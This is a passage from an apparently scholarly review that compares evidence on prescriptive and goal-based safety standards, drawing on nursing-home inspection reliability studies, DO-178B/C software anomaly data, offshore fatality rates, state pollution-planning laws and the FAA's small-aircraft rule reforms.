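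These experiments also measure only whether people are willing to comply, but an unsafe design may come from a developer who tried hard and misunderstood the problem. A finance officer who misclassifies a lease generally knows what the alternative was, but an engineer who misses a failure mode is unaware of it. The experiments record one person's decision over a few minutes, whereas many people usually work on a safety case over months or years, and some of them have the job of finding fault with it.

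### Thirty-one broad standards

In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) studied how inspectors judge compliance with very open requirements. After a series of scandals, the Australian government introduced 31 new standards for nursing homes in 1987. For instance, staff had to respect residents' dignity, and the home had to provide a "homelike environment". Critics called the standards "motherhood statements". Braithwaite and Braithwaite agreed at the time, convinced that inspectors could not apply such wording consistently. They were embarrassed to discuss the standards with American regulators, who had far more detailed ones.

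To test consistency, the researchers sent a second assessor into homes during the government's ordinary inspections. They used a quota sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, chosen to vary in size, for-profit or non-profit ownership, and type of inspection team. Only one home refused. The official team of two or three inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. The second assessor, one of two experienced nurses, worked alone at the same time and was not allowed to discuss the standards with the team.

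Both sides rated each standard as met, action required or urgent action required. The researchers compared the ratings three times:

- before the two sides had seen each other's ratings;
- after they had met to discuss their differences;
- after the home had answered the team's findings.

On the "homelike environment" standard, the blind ratings matched in 88 per cent of homes, and the ratings after discussion matched in 94 per cent, though nobody the researchers knew would have expected this standard to be reliable. Braithwaite and Braithwaite also added up each home's ratings to give a total compliance score. The reliability coefficient for that total was 0.93 for the blind ratings, 0.96 after discussion and still 0.96 after the homes had replied. The coefficient would be 1 if the two sides had ranked and spaced the homes identically.

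About half of the disagreements arose because the two sides had collected different information, and the rest because they interpreted the standard differently. More precise wording could help with interpretation, but it would not help an inspector notice something she had missed. The lone nurse admitted missing something more often than the team did, even though she usually stayed longer.

The managers of the homes understood the standards much as the inspectors did. The researchers asked 410 directors of nursing to rate their own homes soon after an inspection. Their ratings matched the inspectors' in 92 per cent of cases on average, and in 84 per cent for the standard on a homelike environment. The directors rated their homes more generously than the inspectors did, and some may have picked up the team's opinion during the visit. The shared understanding did not come from the wording alone,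 since 93 per cent of the country's directors had attended a course on the standards.

*The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services* (Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1991), the full report on the project, reports 19 tests of reliability and validity. The results strongly supported the reliability of the standards in general but raised doubts about some of them. The evidence is clearly limited, because there were only two independent raters, both more experienced than the average inspector. The Australian government, whose inspectors they were checking, also helped to fund the work. The results show agreement only between inspectors in the same state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought there were serious inconsistencies between states.

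### How much agreement is luck

A high percentage of agreement between inspectors can mean very little. Suppose two inspectors each pass 90 per cent of homes at random, without looking at them. On average, 81 per cent of the homes will pass with both inspectors and 1 per cent will fail with both, so the inspectors will agree 82 per cent of the time.

A statistic called kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, then

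κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Kappa is 0 when inspectors agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. If two inspectors each pass 90 per cent of homes, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 88 per cent, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which is poor. If each passes 58 per cent, chance agreement falls to about 51 per cent, and the same 88 per cent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.75.

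The Australian study is closer to the second case. Homes in the sample met an average of 18 of the 31 standards, or 58 per cent. The average for all homes was 23. The sample's average was lower because the researchers had told their raters to err towards homes with problems. Braithwaite and Braithwaite published a kappa for each standard next to the percentages, and gave two more reasons to doubt that chance explained the results. For 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the homes complied, and the two sides agreed about failures as often as they agreed about passes.

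### American inspectors and their long list

American inspectors worked with far more detailed requirements. Industry groups and consumer groups both wanted precision, because the former thought vague standards were unfair and the latter thought they were unenforceable. Legislators and scientists agreed, and over the years they split each broad standard into several narrower ones. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards. Reformers cut the number to 357, but it soon grew again. Most inspectors also had to check state rules, which brought their total above a thousand.

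Braithwaite and Braithwaite collected three studies in which two teams had inspected the same American homes.

| Place | Homes | Time between inspections | How far the two teams matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | Both teams cited 8 per cent of all the deficiencies found |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25 per cent of the regulations that the first had cited |
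| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58 per cent of all the deficiencies found |

Homes might have changed between visits, but we would expect them to fix problems after the first team left. In Tennessee, the second team found twice as many problems as the first. In Wisconsin, the state's inspectors cited three violations at the middle level of seriousness, and the federal team that followed cited 28. An internal government memorandum concluded that most of the problems the federal team found had existed during the first visit.

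These American figures are not directly comparable with the Australian ones, because they leave out the requirements that both teams passed. Suppose two teams check a home against 500 requirements and each cites ten violations, four of which are the same. Together they have cited 16 different violations and agree on four of them, or 25 per cent. The Australian measure would also count the 484 requirements that both teams passed, which would raise agreement to 488 out of 500, or nearly 98 per cent.

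The Australian figures can also be converted to the American measure. If two Australian assessors each find that a home fails 13 of the 31 standards, and 11 of those failures are the same, they agree on 27 of the 31 verdicts, or 87 per cent, and on 11 of the 15 different failures they found between them, or 73 per cent. That is still higher than any of the American results, so the choice of measure does not explain all of the Australian advantage. Timing may explain some of it, since the Australian assessors visited together, as did the teams in the most consistent American study.

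A British study by Gibbs and Sinclair (1991) tested checklists for inspecting 48 residential care homes. The checklists had a reliability of only 0.38 across inspections four weeks apart, which rose to 0.67 after the researchers removed the less reliable items.

### Why more detail produced less agreement

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched more than a hundred nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States, and thought the American list of standards was too long to use. Australian teams could discuss each of their 31 standards and write down the positive and negative evidence, and they had to, because they would later explain every rating to the home's managers. American teams first decided what was wrong with a home and then searched the list for a regulation to cite. The team leader ticked the rest as met, often without reading them. In one home the food problems looked so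 serious that the team had no time to investigate them properly, so it passed the home on every dietary standard and booked a dietician to visit two weeks later.

This gave inspectors more discretion. They could cite the same problem under one regulation, several or none, depending on how hard they searched and how severe they wanted to be. The unreliability is partly arithmetical, since a longer list of regulations offers more ways to file a problem under the wrong one. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept that, but reply that homes are still treated inconsistently.

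Detailed protocols for checking each standard caused further problems. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number, much as a company can shorten a lease to 74 per cent. Inspectors could also be faulted for investigating beyond the protocol. In New York, an inspector was supposed to judge from the records whether a resident's pressure sore was improving. Instead, she watched staff treat it and found that it was getting worse. Evaluators recorded her departure from the protocol as a cause of unreliability.

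Random sampling of residents was meant to make inspections more scientific, but inspectors often cheated. Some added a resident who had complained of mistreatment, and others chose one with several medical problems to fill several quotas. Four nurses once spent 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for the sample. The United States abandoned the method in October 1990.

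The Australians also had an agreed way to settle what a vague word meant. Two inspectors may never agree on what good food is, but they can usually agree on whether the residents like their food. Inspectors therefore asked the residents, and the same menu could pass in one home and fail in another without any inconsistency. An open requirement can be fairly predictable if everyone knows whose evidence inspectors will use to judge compliance.

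It is less clear that broad wording explains Australia's results. Its standards were few as well as vague, and it also had widespread training, regular discussion and an industry that seldom took its regulator to court. In an earlier Wisconsin project, five two-person teams rated nine homes against just 11 criteria with a reliability of 0.78, which suggests that the small number mattered. A list of 31 precise rules might have worked just as well as Australia's 31 broad ones, but none of these studies tested one. Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledged that the studies were small and flawed, and that their main hypothesis "may simply not be true".

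### Consistent and wrong

Even perfect agreement among the inspectors would not show that they were right. Braithwaite and Braithwaite give the example of a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which produces the same wrong measurement every time.

One Australian standard required homes to help residents keep control of their financial affairs. Inspectors asked the person in charge to explain the system, looked at the documents and asked residents and visitors whether they had any complaints. Different inspectors using this method reached the same verdict. A full audit might have found that the home was stealing from its residents. The audit team's rating would then have been more accurate, but it would have differed from the other inspectors' ratings.

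American nursing-home inspectors systematically checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. They also watched staff treat pressure sores and found serious ones that the home had recorded as milder. Initial inspections in Australia consistently missed such problems. Braithwaite and Braithwaite wanted Australia to adopt some of these checks, and did not think the depth of American inspections had made their ratings inconsistent.

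Agreement between assessors of safety-critical systems also does not show that their judgments are correct. Two assessors who approved every well-written safety case would agree completely, even if some of the cases were unsound. Whether allowing alternatives is worthwhile depends on how many unsound proposals an assessor accepts, and measuring agreement alone does not reveal that number.

### Do open standards demand more of regulators?

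The nursing-home results bear on the claim, made by critics of goal-based standards, that judging open arguments takes more competence than checking fixed methods. To test it, Holloway and Johnson proposed three hypotheses about regulators in the United States and the European Union:

1. They know enough to assess whether a system complies with current standards.
2. They do not know enough to compare the strength of different arguments for the same conclusion.
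3. They do not know enough to assess an argument that a system is safe if it does not rely on compliance with current prescriptive standards.

They considered the first almost certainly true in aviation. Before testing the others, they wanted to survey regulators about their education, training, daily work, knowledge of reasoning, and any gaps they saw in their own preparation. They thought it would be hard to design a good experiment without that information.

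Besides recruiting regulators, the experimenters would need a system realistic enough to be a fair test but simple enough for them to know the right answer. They would also have to write arguments whose strength was not in dispute, and decide how to present them and how much training to give. Only the second hypothesis seemed testable on people who were not regulators. Researchers had run experiments on how well people compare arguments, but Holloway and Johnson knew of none that focused on regulators.

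Support for the second and third hypotheses would not quite prove the critics' case. Regulators who have spent their careers checking compliance with DO-178C have had little reason to practise judging other kinds of argument. If they did badly, the cause might be lack of practice rather than the greater difficulty of the task. A fairer comparison would train one group to apply a prescriptive standard and another to assess open arguments, give both the same amount of training, and then test them on systems with known faults.

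The nursing-home study challenges the critics' assumption that prescriptive standards make an assessor's work easy. Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought American inspectors were better than average among the business inspectors they had observed, but no one could properly check a home against a thousand regulations. A prescriptive standard makes the work easy only if it is short enough to apply. The study does less to settle the critics' worry about goals, although Australian inspectors did apply very open standards consistently without being philosophers or logicians.

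The nurses had advantages that an aviation assessor may not have. They already know what good care looks like, can see much of the evidence for themselves, and can talk to the residents. An assessor who receives an unfamiliar mathematical proof about flight control software has nobody comparable to consult and may have no experience of the method. Judging a familiar activity against broad standards is therefore much easier than judging an open choice of methods in a technical field.

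Holloway and Johnson also concentrated on individuals, because regulators had expressed the worry in terms of individuals, but they agreed with a reviewer that the competence of the whole organisation matters more. The Australian results support the reviewer. The nurse who worked alone missed things that a team noticed, and discussion resolved half of the disagreements about the homelike environment. An experiment that tested regulators alone, without specialists or colleagues to consult, would probably underestimate how well an agency could judge an unfamiliar method.

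## What safety records show

The harm that occurs under a regime is a more direct test of it than agreement between assessors, who can agree and still approve a dangerous system. Researchers have counted software defects, offshore deaths, toxic releases and light-aircraft crashes under different kinds of requirement. None of them could assign firms to regimes at random, so each comparison also reflects other differences between the groups.

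### Defects in the software of a military transport

In the mid-1990s Lockheed sought FAA approval for the C-130J, a new version of its Hercules transport aircraft, and its suppliers wrote the software to DO-178B. The UK Ministry of Defence, the first customer, also required static analysis of the code. In 2003 Andy German of the defence company QinetiQ published anomaly rates from this kind of analysis in CrossTalk, a US defence software journal. DO-178B lets developers choose their programming language, so in Graydon and Holloway's terms the figures compare recipes under one standard.

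| Language | Worst (anomalies per 1,000 lines) | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (automatically generated) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (automatically generated) |
| PLM | – | 20 | – |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

About 1 per cent of the anomalies had safety implications. German estimated that a typical military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical software. At the average anomaly rate for Ada code, that much software would contain 12,500 anomalies, about 125 of them relevant to safety.

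German also found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A, the strictest level of DO-178B, and Level B. Level A requires more demanding test coverage, with tests that show each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. German concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds. If that is right, the extra work for Level A brings very little benefit.

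Dewi Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams at Lloyd's Register, disputes this. Daniels (2014), in *OpenSSL Bug*, a message to a system safety mailing list, explained that the project was short of time and many suppliers delivered their code for analysis before formally verifying it. Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite*, a later message to the same list, said most of the software was delivered this way. There was no reason to expect Level A code to be cleaner if the suppliers had not yet run the extra Level A tests. Martyn Thomas, another member of the list, had taken German's article at face value and wrote that it "certainly misled me". German described such analyses as retrospective, and a second firm, Aerosystems, did part of the work, so some of the code may have been finished when it was analysed. The published figures do not separate finished code from unfinished code.

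The analysts also counted every anomaly they found, from faults that could destroy the aircraft to spelling mistakes in documents. The mission computer's software, written in SPARK, had four anomalies per thousand lines. Daniels notes that the same development process had produced fewer than one per thousand on other projects.

The ranking of languages is more credible than the comparison of levels, and Daniels accepts that SPARK did better than the average Ada program and Ada better than the average C program. But there was only one SPARK program, and it differed from the others in more than language. Its developers had specified it formally and proved parts of its behaviour, and the analysts used a different tool on it. Daniels recalled that the differences between suppliers were greater than those between languages, and that the best C programs had fewer anomalies than the worst Ada ones.

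The program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines came from a company that had never written safety-critical software and had given the job to a single contractor. The program's design did not match its requirements, nor did the code match the design. According to Daniels, the software failed its approval review, and another vendor replaced it. This is a small piece of evidence that outside assessment can catch a bad supplier, whatever method the supplier claims to follow.

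### What the record of airliners can show

The most common argument for DO-178B is that airliners hardly ever crash because of software. When more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, Daniels wrote that nobody had attributed the loss of one in passenger service to software failure. This record sets a limit on how badly the system can be working. If software failures destroyed one aircraft per million flights, a type that made 100 million flights would lose a hundred aircraft, which would be widely known.

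The argument depends on a narrow meaning of "software failure". Peter Ladkin, who compiled a list of computer-related incidents on commercial aircraft, found many in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. In one, a Lufthansa A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after Daniels made the claim, also involved software that behaved as designed. These cases are weak evidence against DO-178B, which relies on a separate process to get the requirements right.

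Pilots also prevent some failures from becoming accidents. A Boeing 777 near Perth pitched abruptly when a unit that supplies air and motion data failed. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally, so the flight counts as a success if safety is measured by lost aircraft. Daniels worried that aviation had relied on automation less than people supposed, and that crews were becoming less able to cope when it failed.

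Even a perfect safety record would not show which part of the system was responsible for it. The computer scientist John Rushby thought DO-178B was probably effective, because its prescriptions came from experience and people carried them out and monitored them conscientiously. But he also pointed to safety culture, experienced organisations and conservative engineering as possible reasons. The standard supplies none of these, and he worried that outsourcing was eroding some of them. No comparable fleet of airliners flies with software developed under a much looser or much stricter regime, so we cannot tell from the record how much each factor contributed. There are no public figures for the defect rate at any DO-178B level or for the effect of any single objective.

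DO-178C is even harder to judge. It was less than three years old when Daniels wrote, so nearly all of that record belongs to earlier editions. The record also doesn't show whether alternative methods are safe, because the Airbus A380, on which proof replaced some unit tests, is counted with all the aircraft whose makers used ordinary testing.

### Deaths and injuries offshore

Offshore oil and gas seems to offer the comparison that aviation lacks. Britain and Norway rely heavily on goals and on operators' own management of risk, while the United States relied mainly on detailed rules for decades. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, a national commission's report to President Obama compared deaths per 100 million hours worked. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* summarises the commission's figures.

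| Who collected the data | Period | Fatality rate compared with Europe's |
|---|---|---|
| International Association of Drilling Contractors | 2004–09 | United States, five times as high |
| International Association of Oil & Gas Producers | 2004–09 | North America, nearly four times as high |
| International Regulators' Forum | 2007–09 | United States, eight times as high |

All three estimates show a difference in the same direction, and a fourfold difference is too large to dismiss. But the estimates range from fourfold to eightfold for nearly the same years, partly because they cover different firms and regions. "Europe" also includes countries other than Britain and Norway.

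Such rates are also based on few hours of work. According to BOE, a blog on offshore energy, people worked 41.2 million hours offshore in Norway and 42.4 million in Britain in 2020. One more death would have raised either country's rate for the year by about 2.4 per 100 million hours. A disaster that killed eleven people, as Deepwater Horizon did, would have raised it by about 26. The commission's data end in 2009, so they leave out Deepwater Horizon, the accident that led to the inquiry.

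Injury figures are much harder to compare than deaths, which are easy to define. Oil & Gas Journal's *Evaluating Offshore Drilling Risks* describes British statistics that separate major injuries, after which people can never return to the same job, from injuries that cost at least three working days. These are raw counts, not adjusted for hours worked. The American measure in the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) is a rate per 200,000 hours, and one version includes anyone moved to lighter duties. That version would include a driller who hurts a hand and does paperwork the next day, but the British statistics may not.

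Some studies count workers instead of hours. *Fatal Injuries in Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (Gunter, Hill and colleagues, 2013) reported 27.1 deaths a year per 100,000 workers in American oil and gas extraction from 2003 to 2010, onshore and offshore combined. Comparing this figure with a European hourly rate requires guessing how many hours each person worked. The rate would be 13.6 deaths per 100 million hours if each worked 2,000 hours a year, and 9.0 if each worked 3,000.

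The offshore industries also differ. According to the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a chapter of their 2018 report, the American regulator oversees more than 2,000 facilities in shallow and deep water in the Gulf of Mexico. The North Sea has far fewer, but many are massive structures with hundreds of workers. Most British and Norwegian operators are large multinationals, which have more resources for assessing risks than small companies. These operators might have had fewer deaths than American ones even under American rules.

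The regimes also differ less than their labels suggest. Britain requires safety cases in addition to specific rules for common, well-understood hazards. The United States has since required operators to run safety and environmental management systems in addition to following its detailed rules, so later comparisons are between two regimes that each mix prescription and flexibility.

Finally, most offshore deaths and injuries come from drilling, maintenance and helicopter flights, and the National Academies warn that reducing these may have little effect on the risk of an explosion or a capsized platform. Safety cases are meant mainly to prevent such disasters. So although the fatality rates are decent evidence that European offshore work was less deadly in those years, they do little to show that safety cases were the reason.

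### States that made factories plan

A study of American factories deals with some of these problems. During the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws on toxic chemicals that required each plant to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The laws did not limit releases or specify equipment. The National Academies would call this a macro-means requirement, and like the safety case, it leaves firms to find their own solutions.

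Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some in states with a planning law and some elsewhere. The study compared changes over time, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between plants. Suppose average releases fell from 100 tonnes to 70 in the states with the law and from 100 to 80 in the others. The law's estimated effect would be 10 of the 30 tonnes, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

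Plants under the planning laws cut their total releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source, which supports the idea that planning led managers to change how they worked.

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied nearly 6,500 plants that reported their releases every year from 1988 to 2003. They found that state pollution-prevention programmes cut a plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 per cent on average. The programmes included technical advice, seminars, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting, so the figure is not an estimate of what compulsory planning achieves.

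Bui and Kapon also describe why the effects of flexible laws are hard to measure. The federal Clean Air Act imposes technology standards on chemicals that make up about half of all reported releases by weight. Researchers who ignore this could credit a flexible state law with reductions that the prescriptive federal one produced. Even those who tried to exclude these chemicals could fail, because the official database mislabelled some of them. All 17 chemicals in one federal programme came under the Act, but the database marked only two of them. When Bui and Kapon separated the chemicals themselves, they found that technical advice reduced releases only of substances that no prescriptive rule covered.

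They also found that ideas spread through industries to plants in other states. If this also happened after the planning laws, the plants in Bennear's comparison group would have improved too, and the laws would have done more good than the comparison suggests.

The results could also be biased in the other direction because plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from a change in reporting. Total weight is also a crude measure of harm, since a plant could release fewer tonnes of something more poisonous.

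Researchers who study the same programme often disagree. Bui and Kapon cite two papers that found significant effects from a voluntary federal scheme to cut 17 priority chemicals and two that did not. Bennear's result is still the best evidence here that a requirement to plan can change outcomes, because the study covers so many plants and compares their changes over the same period. But it mostly compares planning with no planning, so it doesn't show whether the same states would have done better by specifying the equipment plants had to install.

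### A trial run with light-sport aircraft

An earlier experiment influenced what people expected when the United States rewrote its rules for small aircraft in 2016. In 2004 the FAA created a category for very light two-seat aircraft. Their makers declare that the aircraft meets a consensus standard, rather than going through the usual design approval. Manufacturers, regulators and other experts write the standard together through ASTM International, a standards organisation.

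Taylor and Dinh (2015), in *The Economic and Safety Impacts of Performance-Based Regulation and Consensus Standards*, reviewed the results for the FAA. ASTM estimated that approval under the new process cost $10,000 to $20,000, compared with $20 million for a conventional new model. Taylor and Dinh thought the comparison was strained because the aircraft differ so much in size and complexity, but they accepted that the new process was cheap. Manufacturers had introduced more than 130 designs, and buyers could get autopilots and whole-aircraft parachutes without the cost of conventional certification.

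The accident figures are less clear. Research from 2009 found a fatal accident rate of just over 5 per 100,000 flying hours, twice the rate for personal flying in conventional small aircraft. In 2012 Paul Bertorelli of *The Aviation Consumer* examined 1,440 aircraft from the ten largest manufacturers, which had flown 960,000 hours from 2005 onwards. He found a rate of 1.4, compared with 1.2 for general aviation. That is about 13 fatal accidents, compared with the 11 or 12 expected at the general aviation rate. With so few accidents, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

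The choice of baseline matters just as much. The 2009 research implies a rate of about 2.5 for personal flying, roughly double the figure Bertorelli used for general aviation. Against the higher baseline, a rate of 1.4 would make light-sport aircraft look safer than competing aircraft.

Accidents of all kinds were more common than in general aviation for eight of the ten manufacturers, often several times more common, though most were not fatal. Most happened when pilots lost control on the runway. Taylor and Dinh's sources blamed the aircraft's low weight, which makes them harder to land in gusts and crosswinds, and experienced pilots who expected them to handle like heavier ones. Neither explanation involves the consensus standards, and the low weight came from a prescriptive rule that limited most types in the category to 1,320 pounds. The FAA had also let people fly these aircraft with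 a driving licence instead of a medical certificate, which changed who was flying them.

FAA inspectors visited 30 manufacturers for a 2010 assessment and found many violations of the consensus standards, including missing records. The head of the manufacturers' association replied that a missing document does not mean an aircraft was badly built, only that nobody can prove how it was built. That lack of proof is a considerable weakness in a system that relies on manufacturers to declare their own compliance.

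### The small-aircraft rules after 2017

The larger reform covers aircraft of up to 19,000 pounds and 19 passengers, which the FAA regulates under Part 23 of its rules. Studies in 2009 and 2013 had found that the existing requirements were out of date and hindered new safety technology. Congress told the agency to streamline approvals, and the FAA (2016) replaced the detailed design rules with broad ones. Thirty-two regulations on the design and placement of instruments became one, which requires conspicuous markings that make each instrument's function clear. The new rules took effect in August 2017.

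For every broad rule, an applicant now needs a means of compliance that the FAA accepts. This can be an ASTM standard, the applicant's own method, or the old prescriptive text. Because a project under the new rules may still follow the old text, comparing safety records before and after the rewrite gives weaker evidence about the effect of flexibility. Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Overhauls General Aviation Airworthiness Standards* (2016) reports that the rewrite also added standards aimed at loss-of-control accidents. If those accidents become rarer, the added standards may explain more of the improvement than the freedom to choose a method.

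The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first three years of the FAA's new rules in *Aviation Certification* (2020). Its auditors interviewed 13 manufacturers and staff at four of the FAA's eight certification offices. By July 2020 the FAA had approved 11 modifications to existing aircraft under the new rules but no new aircraft designs, though 11 were under review.

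Certification had not become faster. FAA staff and manufacturers said it could take longer than before, and one applicant waited two years for full approval of its means of compliance. The FAA accepted a first set of ASTM standards in May 2018 and made no decision on others until September 2020, while ASTM issued four updates. Nobody had produced a document linking the standards to the rules they were meant to satisfy. Staff at one office said an applicant had to write ten times as much documentation as under the old system.

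Some reviewers and companies also checked new proposals against the old rules, in case a proposal had missed an important technical detail. This suggests the old rules were still useful as a record of what can go wrong, even to people who no longer had to follow them.

FAA officials expected reviews to speed up with experience, and later figures support this. In 2022 the agency gave its staff a table linking standards to rules and a guide to reviewing means of compliance. In March 2025 it told GAO that approval times under the new rules had fallen. But the comparison is with the slow early applications, so it does not show that approval is faster than it was before 2017. The later projects may also have been simpler.

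The FAA measures innovation by how few special conditions and exemptions it issues, but that count can be low even if nobody invents anything. Under the old rules, the agency issued a special condition when a novel design did not fit the text, or an exemption when an applicant needed relief from it. By March 2025 it had issued neither for an aircraft under the new rules, which officials took as a sign of progress. Applicants do avoid a slow procedure, but a rule broad enough to cover almost any design will rarely need a special condition. The count also leaves out the time applicants spend getting an unusual means of compliance accepted. A count of aircraft fitted with new safety equipment would be a better test, but the FAA did not offer GAO one.

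There is no evidence yet on whether the new rules have changed accident rates. The FAA tracks safety trends by fleet, but it told GAO that very few aircraft approved under the new rules were in service and that it would be "quite some time" before it could compare them with older ones. If the old fatal accident rate were 1.2 per 100,000 flight hours, researchers would need about 15 million flight hours to have a good chance of detecting a 20% drop. A thousand aircraft flying 200 hours a year each would take more than 75 years to fly that many.

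The agency has nevertheless extended the approach. Its MOSAIC rule, issued in July 2025, drops the weight limit for light-sport aircraft and still relies on consensus standards. The rule's provisions for certifying aircraft took effect only in July 2026, so aircraft certified under them have no safety record yet.

GAO's review made the new rules easier to evaluate. In 2020 the FAA could not list all the projects under those rules, because its notification system did not record which version of the rules applied. Staff have been able to enter the version since 2024. To compare different means of compliance, they would also need to record which one each project used.

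### How the National Academies judged the evidence

A National Academies committee set out to compare types of regulation for high-hazard industries. In *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of its 2018 report, the committee wrote that claims about the advantages of each type were "too often anecdotal". It found a lack of systematic research on which types work, for which problems and under what conditions. It considered general lists of advantages and disadvantages little more than a starting point.

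Part of the difficulty is that catastrophes are rare, as Coglianese and Menzies explained in The Regulatory Review. But the committee also expected a rule's results to depend on the problem, the industry and the regulator as well as on the rule's design. On this view, a small American gas utility could not learn much about its own case from a good result among North Sea multinationals under a well-funded regulator. Many such utilities complained when the US pipeline regulator required them to develop management programmes, and said they would rather have clear instructions.

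The committee suggested that regulators and industry collect data on near misses and other warning signs, which are common enough to reveal a trend. It doubted that such measures track the risk of a major accident closely enough to serve as enforceable limits. But they could show whether a rule change was having any effect, years before the accident record could.

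## What practitioners and regulators report

Much of the argument about flexible standards rests on the experience of people who work under them or enforce them, because there are so few usable records. They know things that accident counts don't show, such as which requirements engineers misread and where safety cases go wrong. They are less reliable on which kind of standard prevents more accidents, because many know only one kind well and serious failures are rare under either. Suppose one method leaves a dangerous fault in 1 in 100 systems, and a worse method does so in 1 in 20. An engineer who has built ten systems with the worse method has a 60 per cent chance of never having built one with such a fault, and could honestly recommend the method.

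### The same brakes, assured twice

In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification*, Hawkins, Habli and colleagues (2013) worked out how a developer could assure the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes, first with a safety case and then under DO-178C. They compared the two approaches on clarity, rationale, amenability to review, predictability and effort.

The safety case showed more clearly how the evidence related to safety, because the developer had to connect each piece of evidence to a claim about the brakes. DO-178C clearly specified what to produce but did not state that connection. The safety case also gave a better rationale, because the developer had to explain why the evidence was sufficient for this particular system. Holloway and Graydon found the same gap in DO-178C when they tried to reconstruct the reasons behind its objectives.

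DO-178C made it easier for an assessor to check whether the developer had complied, while the safety case made it easier to judge whether the evidence was adequate. DO-178C was also more predictable, because a developer knows the objectives at the start of the project, whereas a safety case succeeds only if the assessor finds it convincing. The comparison doesn't show which approach takes more effort, because nobody took the brakes through both processes and recorded the hours.

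The DO-178C evidence came from reviews, tests, coverage measurements and traceability records, and dealt mainly with correctness. It did not include a hazard analysis of the software itself, in which engineers ask how each part of the design could contribute to an accident.

Suppose, for example, that an aircraft's braking software briefly releases the brakes whenever a wheel stops turning, to prevent a skid. A designer adds a filter to smooth the wheel-speed signal. After a hard landing, the filtered signal stays at zero for a second although the wheel is already turning, so the software releases the brakes just when the aircraft needs them. The software could still pass every test written from its requirements, but an engineer analysing hazards would ask what happens if the speed reading arrives late. Under DO-178C, developers must report requirements that emerge during design to the people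 responsible for system safety. This offers some protection, but only if someone records the filter's delay as a requirement.

The study covers one system, on paper, and its authors had spent years developing safety-case methods at the University of York. Experts in a method usually apply it better than a contractor who is new to it, so the comparison is probably biased toward the safety case. The finding that DO-178C was more predictable is more persuasive because it goes against the authors' preference.

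Some companies may also think DO-178C is more rigid than it is. In response to a question from industry, a topic paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) confirms that the activities described in DO-178C are optional, but concedes that the standard may not have explained this clearly enough. A company that misreads the activities as mandatory gives up flexibility it already has, and its engineers may then blame the standard for being prescriptive.

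### Aviation engineers on DO-178B

In 1998 the FAA asked a team of independent experts to find out why companies complained about the approval of aviation software. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) describes two workshops where people from industry and government discussed the problem. Participants at the first raised more than 200 concerns about DO-178B and the approval process, and the team condensed these into 14. One was that DO-178B left too little room for innovation.

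Participants at the second workshop ranked the concerns, and the team used the ranking and the FAA's advice to choose six for further study. These included inconsistent interpretation of policy by different FAA offices, a shortage of information about the process, and doubts about whether some required activities were effective. Innovation was not among the six. Hayhurst and colleagues cautioned that the attendees might not represent the industry.

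The complaint about FAA offices qualifies the result of the wheel-brake comparison, because a fixed list of objectives makes approval predictable only if assessors interpret it the same way. A company might find approval more predictable using a safety case at a local office it knows well than using DO-178B at an unfamiliar one.

More than a decade later, *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) reported on a search for cheaper alternatives to DO-178B, again for the FAA. The researchers invited 490 people to an online poll and received 64 usable replies. Ninety per cent of the respondents had worked in aviation, and more than half had over 20 years' experience of software assurance.

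Eighty-three per cent of respondents thought their company's standard effectively guided the development of safe software, and 95 per cent said their company's standards included DO-178B. Thirty per cent found their standard difficult to use. Almost half said the assurance process increased costs, and 57 per cent said it reduced errors. So at least a quarter called their standard effective without saying that the process reduced errors. They may have valued it for other reasons, such as the discipline it imposes on a project.

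The 83 per cent represents 53 people and is hard to interpret because the response rate was low. The share of all those invited who think their standard effective could be anywhere from 11 per cent, if everyone who did not give a usable reply disagreed, to 98 per cent, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but the poll cannot show where in that range the true figure lies.

Most respondents also could not compare DO-178B with a regime based on safety cases. Among the 27 who had worked on large projects, only two (7 per cent) used assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. Many respondents answered "not applicable" when asked how much formal methods and assurance cases contributed to safety. Their approval of DO-178B is therefore evidence that experienced engineers can work with it, but little evidence of whether they would do better with more freedom.

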